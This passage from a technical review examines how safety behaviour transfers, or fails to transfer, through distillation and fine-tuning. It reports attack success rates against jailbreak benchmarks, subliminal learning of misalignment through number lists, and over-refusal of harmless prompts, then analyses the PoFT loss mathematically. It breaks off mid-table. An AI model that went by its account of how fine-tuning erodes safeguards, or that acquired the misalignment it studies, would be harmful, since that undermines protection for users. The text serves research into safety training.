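Refusals respond to the same treatment. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added a few hundred unsafe requests with safe responses, generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, to Alpaca-style training data. The resulting models complied with far fewer harmful requests than models trained on the ordinary data alone. With too many safety examples, they also started refusing harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. A base model can therefore acquire refusals by imitation if somebody puts refusals in the data. (The PoFT experiments include a run with regenerated responses, but it measured instruction following, not refusals.)

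Refusals learned from an aligned model's outputs may not survive later fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model distilled on a safety-pretrained teacher's own responses. The distilled model's average attack success rate was 0.31% at first and rose to 15.47% after fine-tuning on the GSM8K math dataset.

### When an aligned model learns from a safer one

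A safer teacher should at least not make a target model that already has some safety training less safe. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with seven teachers and six target models. The teachers were all reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Six were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The target models were small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

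The training method was OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The teacher receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and a final answer. A separate model, Llama Guard, screens out unsafe responses. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt and runs supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning and answer, so that the target model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The prompts came from a set of about 41,000, mostly harmful and labelled by category. The table below gives the attack success rate on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts for four of the target models.

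| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.4% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.0% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.1% | 20.8% | 25.1% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.6% | 24.0% | 35.5% | 21.0% |
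| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.3% | 18.8% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4% | 67.3% | 35.5% | 54.2% |

In 13 of these 28 combinations, the target model ended up less safe than it began, though two of the declines were smaller than half a point. The larger teachers had given fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but training on their outputs did not reliably produce safer models than training on the smaller teachers' outputs. Llama-3.2-1B became much safer with the 8B teacher and much less safe with the 70B one. A teacher's occasional harmful responses can't easily explain this, because the filter had removed the responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful, and Llama Guard also scored the final tests.

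The results also depend on the benchmark. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR fell from 40.5% to between 18.8% and 35.2%, depending on the teacher. On PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly revises its request, the ASR fell from 68% to 18% with the 70B teacher, which had raised the model's ASR on WildJailbreak. Deliberative alignment clearly made this model more resistant to some kinds of attack, but not all.

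Stronger teachers did usually help with general ability. After training, Qwen2.5-14B solved 44.2% of GSM8K problems with the 1.5B teacher and 87.1% with the 32B one. QwQ was an exception: with it as the teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 5.7% of the problems, compared with 36% to 46% with the other teachers of 7B or more. Pathmanathan and Huang don't isolate the cause, but something about QwQ's text, perhaps its length, seems to have suited these models badly. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mismatch for ordinary chat ability and attributes it to how compatible the teacher's responses are with the base model.

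For many of the prompts where a trained model's first response was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled responses were safe. The unsafe responses also had a lower average KL divergence between the trained model and its starting copy, so the model tended to fail where its predictions had changed less. Imitation had added a new way of responding without removing the old one, and chance partly determined which one appeared.

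This suggested a remedy, which was to sample eight responses and choose the one for which the trained model's internal state least resembled the starting copy's. When the researchers compared these states at the same middle layer in every model, the attack success rate fell by a relative average of 28.2% on DAN and 31.3% on WildJailbreak. However, accuracy fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a subset of MMLU, and every answer requires generating eight samples.

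Reinforcement learning after imitation did not close the gap between teachers. With the 8B teacher, it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 26.5% to 10.2% but raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 11.0% to 34.1%. The 11.0% had been the best result in its column of the results table.

### Training on refusals and becoming less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to improve refusals in languages other than English. They collected responses from a teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages, and fine-tuned three chat models that already had safety training on them. They then tested the models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, some of which did not appear in training. The teacher gave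 unsafe responses to only 3.1% of the test prompts. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

All three target models had a higher attack success rate after the training. The researchers then repeated the training on only the responses that another model had classified as simple refusals, about 57% of the total.

| Target model | Before | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only |
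|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose change in ASR could be due to chance. Llama did give significantly fewer safe responses, because more of its output was invalid. Three larger models (12 to 14 billion parameters) also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small add-on gave nearly the same result (19.8%), and none of the learning rates tested improved safety overall.

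The responses that the second run left out were mostly what Zhang, Liu and colleagues call boundary examples, such as a nuanced answer about controversial history, a role-play that the teacher steered somewhere harmless, or an answer to a multiple-choice question about which reply is safe. About a third of o1-mini's responses were of this kind. A capable teacher can limit its answer to the part of a sensitive question that is acceptable to answer. A smaller model trained on these helpful-looking replies may learn mainly to reply to sensitive prompts. That would also fit the evidence on shallow safety, since these responses open like ordinary helpful answers.

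The improvement from simple refusals is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. The main comparison contains no harmless prompts, so it can't rule out over-refusal, and the filtered dataset was much smaller. GSM8K accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points in the first run and stayed down in the second. Gemma's attack success rate still more than doubled after training on only brief refusals from a safer model, so boundary examples can't be the whole explanation.

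Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose two more causes. The target models may have amplified the teacher's rare mistakes, though the researchers did not test this separately. Catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a narrow task overwrites earlier abilities, may also have played a part, and the loss in maths supports this second explanation. They also cite a concurrent study in which training on a teacher's full token probabilities damaged safety more than training on its text.

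Some of the rise in ASR reflects better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's responses to Swahili prompts were invalid. That share fell by about 10 points and the unsafe share rose by about as much, so the model had become better at writing coherent harmful answers. Llama's ASR instead fell by 3 points in both Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data.

### Training on an aligned model's harmless answers

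Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, considered someone who wants a cheap copy of a medical model and can only send it questions. They sent Meditron-7B 48,000 questions from public medical datasets, kept 25,000 of the answers, and trained Llama-3-8B on them for about $12. All the questions were benign, so the training data contained no refusals.

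They then tested the models with requests for material such as fake prescriptions, self-harm methods and dangerous home treatments, starting from 50 hand-written prompts in ten categories. The copy gave unsafe responses to 86% of the adversarial prompts, Meditron to 66%, and the original Llama-3-8B to 46%.

Jahan and Sun conclude that skills pass from teacher to copy while alignment doesn't. Their results support a more modest conclusion, because the teacher, Meditron-7B, had little safety to pass on. They describe it as safety-aligned, but it fails two-thirds of the safety test. Its developers made it by continuing to pretrain Llama-2 on medical text, which is not safety training. The target model was safer than its teacher at the start, so becoming more like the teacher would by itself have made it less safe.

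But it ended up well past the teacher, which imitation alone doesn't explain. Ordinary fine-tuning damage probably explains the rest, since the training data had 25,000 direct answers and no refusals, and the learning rate was high. The experiment didn't train the same model on answers to the same questions from another source, such as doctors or Llama-3 itself, which would have shown how much of the damage came from Meditron.

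DeepSeek's distilled models pose a similar problem at a larger scale. R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, and learned from data chosen mainly to teach reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that distilled models of this kind were less safe than the safety-trained models they came from. They also found more harmful material in the written reasoning than in the final answers, so a test that covers only the answers will miss some of it. R1 did worse on safety than OpenAI's o3-mini in their tests, so the distilled models' lower safety could come from a teacher with weaker safeguards or from the usual loss caused by fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Most of the smaller R1 distillations started from base models, so they have no earlier safety training to compare with.

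Of these experiments, the one by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that learning from a safer teacher can make a model less safe, because o1-mini was safer than the models that learned from it and the data contained refusals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

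Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers made a misaligned teacher by training a model on insecure code, as in the emergent misalignment experiments, and had it write number lists. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on lists from ordinary teachers.

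The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and target models came from different starting models. For example, number lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't influence Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial weights, could influence each other.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's own training move it a small distance to $\theta_0+\varepsilon v$. The vector $v$ contains everything the teacher learned, owls included. For any input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $\varepsilon Jv$. If the target model takes one small gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its parameters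 change by

$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Jv,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the model against the direction of the teacher's training, and usually moves it partly in that direction, whatever $x$ is about. This guarantee fails for a target model with different initial weights, because it has a different $J$ and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to $v$. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result that also covers the cross-entropy loss. Their proof explains their experiments only approximately, because it concerns one small step on the teacher's full outputs, while the experiments used many steps on sampled text.

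In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts was often enough to suppress the effect.

A Llama model trained on GPT-4's answers probably can't pick up hidden traits this way, so it probably learns only what the text shows. A developer who uses one fine-tuned version of a model to train another has more reason to worry, because reading and filtering the data won't catch the problem. The mathematics applies equally to good and bad traits, so a safety-trained teacher might pass some caution to another model built from the same base, even through harmless text. However, Cloud and colleagues tested preferences and misalignment, not refusals.

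The results from Pathmanathan and Huang give little reason to rely on the teacher and target sharing a base model. Their teacher R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and their target Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both descend from Qwen2.5-14B, although each had a great deal of separate training afterwards. The target's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 15.4% with that teacher and 9.8% with the smaller, unrelated R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

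## The preference-oriented objective and how it weights examples

Aligned models can also influence fine-tuning without writing any of the training responses. In preference-oriented supervised fine-tuning (PoFT; Fan et al., AAAI 2025), aligned models only score existing responses by mean log-likelihood, and training pushes the target model to give each response a higher score than the aligned models do.

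PoFT is meant to cope with bad data. Large SFT datasets contain wrong, garbled and irrelevant responses, and cross-entropy gives every example the same weight. A response is more likely to be bad when several aligned models all give it a low likelihood, so PoFT makes the target model learn less from it.

The "preference" in PoFT is a rule that Fan and colleagues set in advance: the target model should outscore the aligned models on every example. No model generates text during PoFT, and nobody compares two answers.

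The aligned models stay frozen, so a developer can score the dataset once before training and store one number per example. Fan and colleagues used three aligned models: Zephyr-7B-sft-full, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-6B-Chat. All three follow instructions, but they differ in safety training. Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, whereas Zephyr-7B-sft-full is Mistral-7B-v0.1 with only SFT on UltraChat, a general chat dataset.

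### A contest between models

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of pairwise contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength $\lambda$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

A team three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins 75% of the time. If we write each team's strength as $\lambda=e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the formula becomes $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The probability of winning then depends only on the difference between the two scores.

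In preference training, the competitors are usually two responses to the same prompt, and human judgments supply the results. Fan and colleagues instead use the formula "to rank models rather than to rank data". The competitors are the target model and the aligned models, and they compete to predict one fixed text. The target model's score is its mean log-likelihood, $r_\theta$. If the response $y$ has $T_j(y)$ tokens in the tokenizer of aligned model $j$, that model's score and the average over all the aligned models are

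$$r_j=\frac{1}{T_j(y)}\log p_j(y\mid x),\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}r_j,$$

and the loss is

$$L_{\text{PoFT}}=-\log\sigma(r_\theta-\bar r).$$

Here $M$ is the number of aligned models. Averaging their log-likelihoods lets one very low score pull down the result. For example, scores of −0.6, −0.7 and −3.2 average −1.5, even though two of the three models predict the text well.

Fan and colleagues set the probability that the target model wins to 1 for every example, so the loss uses no real contest results. Like cross-entropy, the loss for an example is lowest when the target model predicts every token with certainty, so PoFT and SFT have the same ideal solution for any single example. They weight examples differently, which matters while the model is still learning and when it can't fit them all.

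### What dividing by length does

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives one reason to divide log-likelihoods by length. The method trains a model to prefer one response over another, and without the division, training would have to inflate the probability of a long preferred response to rank it above the other. PoFT compares different models on the same response, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way.

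PoFT divides by response length to keep the sigmoid in a useful range. A gap of 0.3 per token adds up to 60 over a 200-token response, and $\sigma(60)$ is indistinguishable from 1. Without this division, almost every long example would therefore count fully or not at all.

Fan and colleagues also say that dividing by the number of tokens deals with differences between tokenizers, but it does so only partly. Suppose two models assign a text the same total log-probability of −200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their mean log-likelihoods are −0.8 and −1.0, although neither model predicts the text better. Dividing by the number of characters would avoid this. In ordinary English, the ratio between two tokenizers' counts is fairly steady, so the error shifts every example by a similar amount and hardly changes which ones count most. It could matter more in a dataset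 that mixes English with code or other languages.

### The gradient

Let $d=r_\theta-\bar r$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-d})$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-\sigma(-d)$. The aligned models' scores don't depend on the target model's parameters, so $\nabla_\theta d=\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PoFT}}=-\sigma(\bar r-r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta=\tau\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}},\qquad \tau=\sigma(\bar r-r_\theta).$$

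For each example, the PoFT gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by a weight $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The weight is easier to read in terms of probabilities. If $P=e^{r_\theta}$ is the target model's geometric mean token probability and $G=e^{\bar r}$ is the corresponding average for the aligned models, then

$$\tau=\frac{G}{G+P}.$$

(One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has $\tau$ in the denominator where $G$ belongs, but the final formula is correct.)

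The weight is above one half while the aligned models predict the response better than the target model does, and falls below one half once the target model predicts it better. PoFT applies one weight to the whole response, so it can't give a bad sentence less weight than the rest of an otherwise good answer. The weight changes only the size of an example's gradient, not its direction.

### A clean response and a corrupted one

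The table compares two responses over the course of training, using illustrative numbers. One is well written and has an aligned score $\bar r$ of −0.8. The other is full of random character errors and has an aligned score of −4. The last two columns estimate how strongly SFT and PoFT raise the score of a typical training token. The estimate is $1-p$ for SFT and $\tau(1-p)$ for PoFT, where $p$ is the target model's geometric mean token probability.

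| Response | $\bar r$ | $r_\theta$ | $\tau$ | SFT push | PoFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, early in training | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Clean, later | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Corrupted, early in training | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Corrupted, later | −4.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

At first, the target model assigns the corrupted response as low a probability as the aligned models do, so the two scores cancel and PoFT gives it a weight of 0.50, barely below the clean response's 0.55. Because SFT changes the model most on improbable tokens, the corrupted response still affects early training more than the clean one, even with PoFT.

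The difference appears once the target model starts to memorise the errors. When its score on the corrupted response rises from −4 to −3, the weight falls to 0.27, and by −1 it is 0.05. At that stage SFT still pushes harder on the corrupted response than on the clean one, while PoFT pushes more than five times as hard on the clean one. PoFT should therefore help most over several passes through noisy data, when SFT would keep memorising the noise. This matches Fan and colleagues' results, in which SFT deteriorates over later epochs and PoFT stays steadier.

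An earlier method, from *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), uses the same difference between two models' scores. It subtracts a reference model's loss on an example from the current model's loss, which in PoFT's notation is $\bar r-r_\theta$. The difference is small if the current model has already learned the example, because its own loss is low, or if the example is mislabelled, because both models' losses are high. On a million clothing images collected from the web, training only on the examples with the largest difference reached the desired accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than training on examples in random order.

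Small differences affect that method much more than they affect PoFT. In the table, the early difference is 0.2 for the clean response and 0 for the corrupted one. A method that keeps only the top-ranked examples would train on the clean response and skip the corrupted one, whereas PoFT trains on both at nearly equal weight.

PoFT could discriminate more sharply between examples if it multiplied the scores by a constant before applying the sigmoid. Meng and colleagues do this in their loss, usually with a factor of 2.0 to 2.5. With a factor of 2.5, the early values of $\tau$ in the table would be 0.62 and 0.50, and the later ones would be 0.32 and less than 0.001. But any mistake in the aligned models' judgment would also have a larger effect.

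### When the aligned models score everything alike

If the aligned models give every response about the same score, their scores provide little information about which responses to trust. Suppose all their scores lie between −0.7 and −0.9, and the target model's score is −0.8. The weights range only from 0.48 to 0.52. Roughly halving every gradient is similar to lowering the learning rate, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel even that because they rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients. The result should be close to ordinary SFT. The weights would still vary a little with the target model's own scores, favouring examples it hasn't learned yet.

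With more varied data, the weights spread out. If the target model's score is again −0.8, a response with an aligned score of −0.5 gets a weight of 0.57, and one with an aligned score of −3 gets 0.10.

Fan and colleagues explain the uneven results across their main datasets the same way. Their aligned models' scores were close together on UltraChat and on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The scores were more spread out on OpenHermes, a set of mostly model-written instruction data, and PoFT's advantage on general benchmarks was largest there. The three datasets also differ in style and subject, so this comparison can't establish the cause, but the pattern matches what the formula predicts.

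Zephyr-7B-sft-full had already been trained on UltraChat, so its high scores there may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset rather than the quality of the responses. Mindermann and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training their reference model on held-out data.

### Good responses that score badly

A response can have a low aligned score because it is bad or because it is unusual. A terse mathematical solution might be correct and still have an aligned score of −2.1. Once the target model's own score for it reaches −0.8, its weight is 0.21. An equally correct but chattier solution in the aligned models' usual style, with an aligned score of −0.4, would have a weight of 0.60 at the same target-model score, almost three times as much. PoFT can therefore favour the aligned models' writing style without using any text they wrote.

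Whether discounting improbable text helps depends on how well the models already know the subject. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Log Likelihood* with a loss that replaces $-\log p$ with $-p$ for each token. This changes the size of the gradient on a training token's logit from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so very improbable tokens contribute almost nothing.

The new loss did much better than ordinary SFT on mathematics, which the models knew well from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% accuracy on five benchmarks with the new loss and 22.7% with ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT did better on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of text characters, where models initially gave the training tokens an average probability of only about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of these puzzles after ordinary SFT and none with the new loss. Ordinary SFT also did better at teaching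 models to follow instructions in languages with little pretraining data. On medical questions, where the models had partial knowledge, the two losses performed about equally well.

PoFT should fail less abruptly on unfamiliar tasks, because it compares the target model's probability with those of other models rather than using the target model's probability alone. If the target and aligned models all give a puzzle's solution a typical token probability of 0.01, the weight $\tau$ starts at 0.50, so the target model can begin to learn. But $\tau$ drops to 0.09 when the target model's probability reaches 0.1, and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.5. PoFT would then be discounting the task just as the target model began to learn it well, especially if the dataset also contained familiar examples with higher weights. This is a prediction from the formula, since Fan and colleagues trained only on general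 instruction data.

### Harmful responses that score well

A fluent harmful answer causes the opposite problem, because PoFT may give it nearly full weight. A safety-trained model assigns low probability to such an answer mostly in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat's loss on 100 harmful answers was much higher on those tokens than on later ones. Averaging over the whole response dilutes those early losses.

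Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, and a safety-trained model gives each of the first five a log-probability of −8 and each of the rest −0.7. The probability of the first five together is $e^{-40}$, so the model would practically never start this way. Yet its mean log-likelihood for the answer is −0.88, compared with −0.70 for a model that gives every token −0.7. If the target model scores −0.70, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 when all the aligned models score −0.88, and to 0.48 when one of three does and the other two score −0.70. A 20-token answer with the same opening would get a weight of 0.14 when all the aligned models give it these low opening probabilities, so PoFT would discount short harmful answers more than long ones.

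Aligned models with deeper safety training might assign harmful answers a lower likelihood. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about safety, and reports that on safety data the trained model differs strongly from its base model throughout the response, not just at the start. If that difference also made the later tokens in harmful answers less probable, the answers' mean log-likelihood would fall further. But PoFT's score measures how predictable a text is, so using it as a safety filter would be risky without a separate check for harmful content. Fan and colleagues didn't measure refusals or harmful compliance, so none of this has been tested with PoFT.

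### Adding responses that the model should avoid

The basic version of PoFT raises the likelihood of every training response, including those it discounts. Fan and colleagues also describe a two-sided version, bi-PoFT, for developers who already know which responses are bad. It applies the original loss to the good set, $D^+$, and reverses the contest on the bad set, $D^-$:

$$L_{\text{bi-PoFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta-\bar r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\sigma(\bar r-r_\theta)\big].$$

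For a bad response, the gradient is $(1-\tau)\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, and a training step lowers the target model's score. If that score has risen to −1 for the corrupted response from the earlier example, the weight $1-\tau$ is 0.95. The weight is 0.50 when the score matches the aligned models' −4, and 0.05 if it falls to −7. Training therefore has little further effect on a bad response once the target model scores it well below the aligned models' score.

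The two-sided version needs reliable labels. Fan and colleagues had them because they made the bad data themselves, by mismatching prompts and responses and inserting character errors. A developer could in principle put harmful answers in $D^-$, but they did not test this.

KTO, a preference-training method that Meng and colleagues include in their comparison, also learns from unpaired good and bad responses. It compares the target model with a frozen reference model, typically the starting copy, and uses the sigmoid without taking its logarithm. Without the logarithm, the gradient becomes very small when an example is far on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas in bi-PoFT it reaches nearly full strength.

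### How PoFT differs from direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the Bradley–Terry model, but to compare two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. They score each response by how much the target model has raised its log-probability relative to a reference model, normally the starting copy:

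$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO and PoFT losses look alike because both take the negative logarithm of a sigmoid of a difference. The difference is between two responses in DPO and between two sets of models in PoFT. DPO needs a judgment about which response is better, while PoFT needs only an ordinary prompt-response pair.

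The reference model also has a different role. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the objective used in RLHF, which seeks high reward but penalises the KL divergence from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for that objective has the form

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward $r$ gives $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the DPO loss. The reference model therefore sets the starting point from which DPO's objective penalises departures.

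PoFT has no such derivation, and its aligned models don't keep the target model close to them. When the target model's score on a response equals theirs, the weight is still one half, so training keeps pushing the score higher. A loss of the same form can limit how much the target model changes if a copy of it from the start of training replaces the aligned models, but Fan and colleagues used outside models to judge data quality.

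Removing the weighting also affects DPO and PoFT differently. DPO's gradient raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ that shrinks as the model learns to separate them. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. Removing PoFT's weight, $\tau$, gives ordinary SFT. PoFT is therefore an alternative to the SFT stage, and a developer can still run DPO afterwards, as Fan and colleagues did in one experiment.

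## What the preference-oriented experiments measured

Fan and colleagues compared PoFT with ordinary SFT on two base models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model with each method on UltraChat, on about 240,000 pairs from OpenHermes, and on the English part of a ShareGPT collection. The aligned models were Zephyr-7B-sft-full, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-6B-Chat. Both methods used the same training settings, and the main runs lasted three or four epochs.

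The main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests chosen by Hugging Face. Five are multiple choice and cover science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. In the sixth, GSM8K, the model writes out its solutions. The average therefore mostly reflects knowledge and reasoning, not how well a model follows instructions.

### A small gain, mostly in maths

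These are the scores after the last epoch.

| Base model | Dataset | SFT | PoFT | Gain | Gain on GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraChat | 63.26 | 63.74 | 0.48 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraChat | 65.71 | 65.90 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 | 5.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 63.06 | 65.23 | 2.17 | 3.41 |
| Mistral-7B | ShareGPT | 63.67 | 64.08 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
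| Llama-3-8B | ShareGPT | 65.44 | 65.66 | 0.22 | 1.36 |

PoFT scored higher in all six comparisons. The comparisons share base models and test questions, so they aren't independent, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck alone.

GSM8K accounts for most of the gain in five of the six comparisons. When Mistral trained on UltraChat, none of the other five tests changed by more than 0.33 points. The 2.35-point gain on GSM8K is about 31 more correct answers out of 1,319, and an accuracy near 43% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Llama-3 on OpenHermes is the exception, improving by at least 1.29 points on every test. Part of PoFT's lead over SFT there comes from SFT getting worse during training. Averaged over the epochs after the first, the lead was 1.11 points, about half of what it was at the end.

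Fan and colleagues also describe PoFT as more stable, because its scores vary less between epochs. That holds clearly on OpenHermes, where the standard deviation fell from 1.62 to 0.50 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.15 for Llama-3. In the four comparisons on the other two datasets, PoFT's scores varied less in one, equally in one and more in two. Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much a score varies by chance.

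In one case, training settings made a much larger difference than the loss. Zephyr-7B-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, scored 58.17. The researchers' own SFT run used the same base model and dataset with different settings and scored 63.26, which is 5.09 points higher, while PoFT added another 0.48.

Learning to outscore the aligned models on the training responses does not make a target model better than them overall. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 68.16 on the leaderboard, while the best PoFT model built from the same base averaged 65.90.

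### Chat benchmarks, and DPO afterwards

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 come closer to measuring instruction following. The paper gives results on these benchmarks only for Mistral-7B. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Dataset | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, PoFT | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 6.35 | 6.52 | 3.98% | 4.10% |
| OpenHermes | 5.09 | 5.93 | 4.86% | 5.96% |
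| ShareGPT | 6.63 | 6.83 | 2.44% | 2.61% |

PoFT again scores higher in every comparison, with the largest gains on OpenHermes. But AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the improvement on UltraChat amounts to winning about one more prompt, and the improvement on OpenHermes to about nine. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Fan and colleagues call the overall difference "fairly minor".

They then ran DPO on both kinds of model, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of judged responses. The average AlpacaEval score was 27.83% for PoFT followed by DPO and 25.09% for SFT followed by DPO. This 2.74-point lead is smaller than the PoFT result's standard deviation of 3.06. PoFT also led by 0.70 points on the leaderboard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, where the standard deviations were smaller. No Mistral model in the earlier comparison exceeded 6% on AlpacaEval, so DPO probably accounts for nearly all of the rise. Zephyr-7B-beta,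 a public model that also went through SFT and DPO, scored lower on AlpacaEval (19.01%) but slightly higher on MT-Bench (7.11 against 7.04).

### Training on bad data

To test PoFT on poor data, Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PoFT and with SFT for ten epochs on Alpaca and on Dolly, two datasets with many weak responses. Performance fell under both methods in the early epochs, then improved steadily with PoFT but kept declining with SFT.

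In a second test, the researchers added 50,000 examples with mismatched responses and character errors to OpenHermes. The noise widened PoFT's lead over SFT, mostly because SFT deteriorated over the later epochs. This supports the idea that PoFT limits how much a model memorises bad responses. But this noise was very easy to detect, since any competent language model gives scrambled, irrelevant text a low likelihood. Fluent answers with factual errors would be a harder and more realistic test.

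The experiments used the same artificial noise to test bi-PoFT, which treats known bad responses as examples to avoid. A bi-PoFT model trained with the noise started behind a PoFT model trained on the original data alone, but later overtook it and held its performance better. Its best score was higher with 100,000 bad examples than with 50,000. The scrambled text may help because pushing down the likelihood of nonsense limits overfitting on the good responses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

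### Changing the models that score the data

If the aligned models' judgments drive PoFT's gains, better judges should produce better target models. Fan and colleagues tried using each aligned model alone, and using the lowest or highest of the three scores for each response instead of the average.

| Aligned score | UltraChat | OpenHermes | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 63.34 | 61.94 | 63.66 |
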